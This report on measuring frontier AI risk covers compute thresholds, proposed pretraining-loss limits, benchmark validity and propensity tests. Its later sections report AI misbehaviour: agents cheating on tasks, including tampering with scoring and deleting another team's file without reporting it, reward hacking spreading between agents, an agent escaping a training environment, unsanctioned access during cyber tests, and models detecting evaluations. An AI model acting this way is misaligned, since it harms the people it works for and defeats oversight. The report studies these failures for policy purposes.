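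But Sacks's objection depends on what a law requires of them. Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers, and California's heaviest duties already depend on revenue. If legislators lowered the compute threshold and kept the revenue test, a start-up with a $3 million model would have few new duties. Sacks would have a much stronger case if they dropped the revenue test.

Some researchers would keep using compute, but only as a first filter. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use a compute threshold to pick out models for closer inspection, but not to decide what safeguards those models need. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at the governor's request, similarly favoured combining compute with other measures. If crossing the threshold only requires a developer to send in a form and some test results, regulators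 can set it low and tolerate many false alarms. The EU's rules are fairly close to this approach, because the Commission can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it.

Regulators could instead cover companies according to their size or spending. Michigan's proposed House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation, it would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. This approach handles a company with many efficient models better than a compute threshold does, and it applies whether or not the models are on sale. But it would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply, and it could burden a large one whose models are harmless. The models that a spending threshold covers also change over time. California's vetoed 2024 bill combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations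 with a cost of $100 million. By early 2025 Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations for a few tens of millions of dollars, so the two tests no longer picked out the same models.

A threshold based on capability comes closest to what legislators care about. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) writes that Epoch AI already expected, based on expert assessments and cybersecurity tests, that leading models could carry out such an attack. A rule tied to those tests might have covered OpenAI's models whatever their compute. But nobody can test a model until it has been trained, and a developer who wants to avoid being covered by the rule would have a reason not to look very hard for dangerous abilities. Compute is still useful because legislators can use it to decide who has to run the tests.

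Legislators could also count users or the kinds of work people give a model. These measures make sense for harms that grow with the number of people exposed, such as fraud or bad medical advice. They would not have helped with the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was testing the models internally.

California may soon rely less on any single threshold. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) mention using compute differently, by limiting the share of it that companies can spend on research and development. This limit would slow progress without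 requiring regulators to predict how dangerous any one model is.

### Does a lower number fix the drift?

The closest parallel in pollution control is the measurement of black smoke. As diesel soot replaced coal smoke, readings calibrated on coal came to overstate the mass of soot in the air. Compute now errs in the other direction. Since legislators set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, newer training methods have produced more capability from the same number of operations, so compute understates the ability of newer models. In both cases, a change in technology was enough to make the proxy less accurate, even without cheating.

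Distillation and computation at the time of use are more like tall chimneys, because the compute total can be accurate while some of the capability comes from somewhere the law doesn't count. Developers have good commercial reasons for both, so their use isn't evidence of evasion. There is also little sign yet that Anthropic has been gaming California's threshold. A company doing so would tend to keep its training totals just below 10²⁶, much as the audit readings in Gujarat fell just below the limit there, but McCandlish wrote that many Claude models were well below the threshold.

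Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would correct for past improvements in training but not for future ones. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a tenfold cut makes up for about 27 months of progress. With Epoch's range of halving times, that period could be anywhere from about 17 months to almost four years. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, which would shorten the period. A threshold of 10²⁵ would still miss the distilled model and the one without safeguards.

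Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If legislators want to catch models with a fixed dangerous ability, they have to keep lowering it as training gets more efficient. If they want to catch only the leading models of the day, they may have to raise it as companies build larger data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in an earlier survey of state bills, reports that critics of California's vetoed bill expected a fixed threshold both to cover routine development and to miss small models with worrying abilities. A law that uses one number for both purposes will have these problems before long.

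Differences in training efficiency between companies are a problem even within a single year. If Anthropic does train more efficiently than its rivals, one of its models at 8 × 10²⁵ operations may be more capable than a competitor's at 1.2 × 10²⁶, yet California's threshold would cover only the competitor's. Lowering the threshold to cover both would be an improvement, but the same problem would then arise among smaller models.

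British researchers were able to convert old black smoke readings only because a few sites had run two instruments side by side. Regulators could similarly require developers above a low threshold to report each model's training compute together with its test results, and use the comparison to reset the threshold every year. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology would have to recommend a change and legislators would have to pass it, which could easily take longer than eight months.

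## Could pretraining loss serve as a shared limit?

A compute threshold counts the operations used in training, so it becomes outdated as developers learn to train more efficiently. Pretraining loss measures part of the result, so it is lower when a new method teaches a model more with the same number of operations. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss to set limits that all the leading developers would agree not to cross.

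### Loss and perplexity

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens the model had to predict, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens. Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

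In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives a probability of 0.10 to "really", 0.50 to "like" and 0.02 to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. They are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, so the loss is 2.30, and the perplexity is 10. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model might give probabilities of 0.20, 0.80 and 0.05, for a loss of 1.61 and a perplexity of 5.

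### The same model can have several scores

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Computer code is full of repeated names and closing brackets, so a model usually predicts it more easily than a novel. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of its own code, which it keeps out of training. Anthropic also uses its own code, so nobody can directly compare the two companies' figures.

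Loss also depends on the training data. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code better, even if it is no better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on data collections from different years. They compared the models using question-answering tests because they decided that comparing loss on one fixed text would not be fair.

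The score also depends on how a model's software divides text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage of 4,000 characters equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,250, the losses are 0.90 and 0.72. A limit of 0.76 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

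This problem is easy to fix by dividing the total by the number of characters, which gives 0.225 for both models. OpenAI employees quickly responded to criticism like Davidmanheim's by saying that the adjustment wasn't hard and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of text, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. He describes this as training a compressor, because good prediction and good compression are equivalent. A compressor can give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. At a loss of 0.91, the average token takes about 1.3 bits to store, and at 0.76 it takes about 1.1.

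OpenAI published its pretraining losses for 13 models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that advances in reasoning and cybersecurity accompanied the improvements in loss.

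Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At that level, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half. He doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them. This is the best reason to consider a limit on loss, because tests can only find capabilities that somebody thought to test for.

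He would also tie the limits to progress in monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In an earlier essay, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reported that this method was becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning down. Loss is therefore a rough proxy for how much a model can do without leaving anything for a monitor to read.

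Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour; Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then set the next limit in the same way.

Pachocki concedes four difficulties:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
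- A loss figure is detached from the tests that tell a developer what to do about a particular danger.
- Loss doesn't count advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, meaning the lowest loss any model could reach.

The floor matters because no model can predict every token, and it is unclear how much of the remaining error is avoidable. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44 percent of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 15 percent if it is 0.30. A drop of 0.07 could be a much bigger advance than it looks.

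On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to provide evidence of adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The two executives called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They argued that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules, and said that OpenAI had hurt its competitive position in September by pausing training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment.

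Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Without those details, their proposal is only a suggestion, though it may be a useful starting point for negotiation.

### Kaplan's data

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to basing a limit on it, since it doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning.

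As evidence, he compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores. The losses below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
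| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of this pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses, but oaoage reports scores of 130, 133 and 140 for them.

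Anthropic built the index itself, so an outside check is useful. Epoch AI's public index gives scores close to Anthropic's, with 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3.

### How well has loss tracked capability?

OpenAI's loss curve supports Kaplan's objection over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and the switch to reasoning models. Someone tracking only the loss would have missed that progress.

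Then the loss fell quickly. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the data and found a decline of about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after February. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one.

It is unclear which rate is the better guide. *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (gw, 2026), argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, the decline should slow once the company has caught up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly due to how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it admits that its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop, and neither point would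 easily account for a change that began in 2026.

The general capability indexes show no matching break in their trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Capability tests let a model work through a problem at length, whereas loss measures each prediction separately.

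Capability rose for almost three years while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved, and then the loss fell sharply without a matching jump in the indexes. The relationship between loss and capability changed within a few months, whereas black smoke readings became unreliable over decades, as diesel replaced coal.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured loss in a way that doesn't depend on how each model divides text. He used a linear fit to predict each model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of their progress would have continued under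 a fixed limit, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

The result was much the same whether he measured loss on web pages, code or other text. That eases another of Ord's worries, that OpenAI's losses fell mainly because its newer models had trained on more code.

Ivanov concludes that a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, but he isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading companies. It could easily overstate the slowdown, because his sample contains only reasoning models. That leaves out the first jump from ordinary to reasoning models, a gain of 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 in about a year. Developers facing a limit would also move people and chips out of pretraining, which might speed up progress elsewhere.

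### Making the score worse on purpose

Under a limit on loss, a developer would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan thinks a company could do this at almost no cost, by changing its training methods so that the loss rises but the model gets no weaker.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable. But if it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

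A subtler version would be enough to get under a limit. Suppose 0.2 percent of the tokens in the test text contain a Z, and a developer makes its model assign each one a probability of one in a trillion. Each of these tokens then adds 27.6 to the total loss, which raises the average by about 0.055. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would score about 0.75, and hardly any user would notice the difference.

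An auditor who looked at the errors token by token would spot this immediately. Larsen and colleagues also want auditors to read the training code and data, and to briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. They are less sure about honest changes that happen to raise the loss. A developer might have good technical reasons for training its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps in a text, and an auditor would struggle to tell whether it was evading the limit.

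Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks it is easy to raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could trivially sabotage its model's score on a known text, but thinks most of the alternatives would be easier to game. Perplexity is at least a number with a definition, while a company has far more freedom when it writes a document arguing that its model is safe.

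### Would effort move somewhere worse?

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, much as ground-level limits on sulphur dioxide encouraged tall chimneys. He considers reinforcement learning the riskier of the two. Anthropic uses thousands of artificial practice environments for this training. If an environment rewards a finished task without checking how the model finished it, the model can learn to cheat. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

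The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and oaoage notes that Kaplan himself calls the evidence preliminary. Developers already invest heavily in reinforcement learning even though pretraining has no limit. The objection depends on how much more they would invest under a limit, and on whether they would build the extra environments carelessly.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. He also wants developers to track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. A capability index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, as the measure behind a limit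 should. But such an index relies on existing tests, so it doesn't fully address Pachocki's worry about abilities that nobody is testing for.

### The case for a limit anyway

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still support the proposal. They consider a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think AI companies should slow down now because alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate, so they are less concerned that nobody can say exactly which loss is dangerous. The limit would miss gains from reinforcement learning, but they think an incomplete limit is better than none unless it crowds out a stronger rule.

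They do think the gap could become decisive. Existing pretrained models may already be good enough that reinforcement learning alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably help build even smarter systems without breaking the limit.

Their other main worry is that unused progress would build up during the pause, because researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods that their companies couldn't apply to the largest runs. If somebody leaked or stole these methods, a developer outside the agreement could advance quickly. A company that broke the agreement, or waited for it to end, could also catch up with the old trend in one jump.

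Suppose the agreement holds loss at 0.76 for a year while research continues at a pace that would have lowered it by 0.10. On the day the agreement ends, developers could start training a model to a loss of 0.66. They would skip the 0.68 to 0.70 range where Pachocki expects new abilities, and nobody would have had a chance to study a model in that range. Loosening the limit in small steps, such as from 0.76 to 0.74, would avoid this if everyone complied.

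Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI lets some potential for faster progress build up. A pause is harmful overall only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and a limit that lasts, or that developers lift gradually, may never lead to a sudden jump. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining. Compliance with that restriction would be considerably harder to check than a loss figure, since a researcher can test an idea on a small model or come up with one without running an experiment.

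### A common text and an outside measurer

Some of these problems have practical remedies. An independent body could choose a reference text, keep it secret and measure every company's loss per character. Secrecy would matter because a developer who knew the text could raise its model's loss by keeping anything similar out of the training data. On ordinary tests, the fear is instead that developers will train on the answers.

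The text should cover many subjects, so that it doesn't favour a company whose models were trained mostly on code. The measurer would also need to replace it as the world changed and parts of it leaked. Each time, the measurer could run some older models on both texts to connect the two scales, as British researchers did by running two smoke instruments side by side.

A fixed procedure would have to specify how much earlier text a model sees before each prediction, since more context usually lowers the loss. It would also have to define where pretraining ends. Otherwise a company could stop at 0.77, call pretraining finished and continue much the same training under another name. Measuring the finished model would be a poor solution, because reinforcement learning can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. EPA avoided similar arguments by defining PM2.5 as whatever its reference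 method collects. That works for air sampling, but a similar definition would be harder to maintain for pretraining because developers change their training methods far more often than anyone redesigns a sampler's filter.

The measurer would need access to unreleased models, because a limit that applied only at release would not cover them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three such models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is clearly more capable than anything Anthropic sells.

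Companies have let outsiders in before, with restrictions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a high level of access but, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence they had found most informative from the published report. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers can't check the analysis for themselves under that arrangement, but this would matter less for a limit on loss, since the public would mainly need to know whether each company had passed.

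None of this would connect loss to harm, even if loss could be measured perfectly. Regulators could defend a limit on PM2.5 because researchers had compared death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities. No similar study relates loss to damage, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that perplexity can't show what an AI agent will do once it has access to other software.

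A better measurement also wouldn't show when to lift the limit. That depends on the milestone in monitoring, and nobody has proposed a unit or a standard test for it, so developers who agreed on a precise limit could still argue indefinitely over whether they had met the condition for crossing it. Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or that they will find out soon.

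## Do tests show how dangerous a model is in use?

Developers can measure a model's training compute and pretraining loss without asking it to do anything dangerous. To learn whether it can break into a network, or would do so without being told to, testers have to give it a task and record what happens. These tests come closer to measuring the harm than anything else available before release, so developers' safety frameworks rely on them heavily.

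Capability tests measure what a model can do, and propensity tests measure how often it misbehaves. Refusals are part of the result in a propensity test, but in a capability test they can hide what the model is able to do, so testers often switch off its safeguards or use a version with less safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, describes using such a version to test how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign.

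### Capability: from a task to a safeguard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for a few dangerous capabilities, including one for AI research. If models could do the work of Anthropic's researchers, AI might improve faster than people could develop safeguards.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to automate AI research with a task called the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, named after a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the company's pace of development. No formula converts a speedrun result into that figure, so METR also relied on a questionnaire and an interview. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic had earlier judged from internal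 measures that Opus 5.5 had not produced a sustained doubling, and it released that model in September.

The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are stated in words. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts both at CB-1 but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic therefore put Fable 5.1 on general sale with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted customers can use it directly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. The two products thus share one set of capability scores, although a stranger with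 bad intentions could get much more help from one than from the other.

A model that passes a capability test can do the task, at least in those conditions. Failing is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more time. Anthropic kept Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because it had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it, and a later model may not have them.

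The thresholds also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revisions to the thresholds for AI research and new weapons. Anyone comparing models over several years therefore needs the underlying results as well as the categories, as with the Air Quality Index.

### Propensity: from a staged situation to a rating

Anthropic worries most about misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developer and users intend. The company runs automated audits that test a model in many staged situations. In one analysis of the transcripts, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 on various traits. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or more (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

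Anthropic's August Risk Report bases its overall rating on eight claims, not on any one of these shares. The claims include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about would do little harm. The rating is given in words, and Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low" after several incidents during cybersecurity tests made the company less certain. Nobody had planned those incidents as a measurement of propensity.

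Outsiders have had limited ways to check the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

### Does a test measure what its name claims?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually has an ambitious name, such as a test of reasoning or safety. Suppose a test of "hacking ability" consists of multiple-choice questions about software flaws. A model trained on many security textbooks could score 95 percent and still be unable to break into anything.

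*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how common such weaknesses are. The 29 expert reviewers found problems in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and calculated the scores. Many definitions were vague or disputed, and only about one article in six used a statistical test to compare models.

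Without such a test, readers can easily mistake chance for progress. Suppose a model can solve 80 percent of all problems of a certain kind. On a benchmark of 500 such problems, it will typically score between 76.5 and 83.5 percent, depending on which 500 the designers happened to choose.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, using 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that this ability was a key component of one of the risk levels in the company's safety framework. The model receives a description of a bug and the unfixed code. It writes a change, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones, with three people checking each.

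Many unfair problems got through anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent). Some tests rejected correct solutions for not matching details that the description never mentioned, such as a function name, "get_annotation", that a programmer could only have guessed. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

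If a model could not honestly solve any of those 82 problems, its highest possible honest score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score was 80.9 percent, so faulty questions accounted for most of the apparent room for improvement.

A model could also score above that ceiling if it had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it referred to a later version of the software, in which the programmers had added the option that the hidden test required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they had memorized. For some problems, each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code.

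Memorized answers make a model look more capable than it is, which might lead a regulator to impose unnecessary safeguards. Faulty tests make it look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous when a low score is a reason to release the model. The memorization didn't require anyone to cheat, since developers routinely train on public code. The longer a test and its answers are public, the more of them end up in training data.

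OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the problems are broken. If only 70 percent are sound, at least ten points of the 80.3 percent score must come from broken problems. Some of the broken problems had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

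OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. This makes memorization less likely but faulty questions harder for outsiders to find. Both audits depended on people being able to read the problems.

### What a cheating rate is a rate of

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a propensity test of how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. Gray Swan gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs in each scenario in which the model cheated, and averages those shares for each model. It keeps its test items private.

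*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

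The average gives every scenario equal weight, so it can conceal very different patterns. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 percent, the same as an agent that cheats in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. A company could avoid the problem with the first agent by keeping that agent away from one kind of task, but the second could cheat on any kind. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps to distinguish these patterns. The averages are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

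A rate of 62.8 percent does not mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on most of the work people give it. The rate in ordinary use depends on how often each situation occurs:

rate in use = sum over situations of (share of use × cheating rate in that situation)

Suppose one real task in 1,000 gives an agent an opportunity to cheat like those in Gray Swan's test, and the agent never cheats otherwise. Gemini 3.8 Flash would then cheat on about one task in 1,600. If one task in ten gave it such an opportunity, it would cheat on about one in 16. The test measures how often models cheat in 25 situations, but not how often those situations arise in real use. Finding that out requires studying real work. A different mix of situations could even change the ranking of the models.

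Instructions also affect test results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The measured tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 percent with no warning to 8.5 percent with the sternest warning, which listed forbidden actions and said that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models, however, cheated more after a warning. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average but solved only 26.1 percent of the tasks honestly. As a measure of hacking ability, the pass rate would therefore have been more than 50 percent too high.

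Testers can also miss cheating. The US standards agency NIST describes its counts as detections by its current tool rather than "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its test records and treats the results as lower bounds. If one agent's cheating is harder to detect than another's, that may account for part of the difference between their scores.

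### What 10,000 clean runs can rule out

Suppose a model goes through 10,000 test runs without a single failure. Its failure rate may be zero, but it may also be too low for the test to detect. Analysts can find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence bound:

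(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A model that failed that often would still have one chance in 20 of completing every run without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures, so the test is compatible with anything from no failures to roughly that many. Testers would need three million clean runs to lower the upper limit to 1,000 failures, and three billion to lower it to one. A total of 300,000 failures might be tolerable if they were clumsy answers, but not if they were useful answers to people building weapons.

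Even this limit is probably too low, because test runs are rarely independent. Testers usually write a limited number of scenarios and repeat each one many times. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios, each run 100 times. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the testers have only 100 observations, and the upper limit rises to 3 percent.

The truth usually lies between these extremes. Statisticians describe how alike the repeats are with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent runs and 1 for identical ones. For m repeats of each scenario, the approximate number of independent runs is:

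effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If each test is repeated 100 times and the results of those repeats have a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 runs provide about as much information as 917 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate becomes 33 in 10,000, or 3.3 million failures in a billion uses. Testers can't estimate the correlation if no run fails, because every result is the same.

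Agents in use can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on whether cheating spreads. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A developer who tests agents one at a time could record a very low failure rate and then see thousands of failures in a single day.

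The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. Some users will look for a way to make a model fail, and once they find one they will repeat it and share it. Other failures happen only under a rare combination of circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases of unauthorized access to real systems in a scan of about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. But all four happened in tests that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. When AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two figures cover different models and tasks, but they show that an average over all runs can be a poor guide to the runs in which a model has an opportunity to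 do damage.

AI testers can lower the detection limit by concentrating their runs on the conditions where failure seems most likely. This finds rare failures in far fewer runs than repeating ordinary tasks. Testers then have to estimate how often those conditions arise in use, and a new product may have no data on that.

### When a model suspects a test

Test scenarios often contain clues that they are artificial, such as an implausible company name or a password left in plain view. As models get better at detecting these clues, testers find it harder to tell whether the behaviour they record would occur in use.

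AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. In 96 percent of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 voices this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, which makes its behaviour in use harder to predict.

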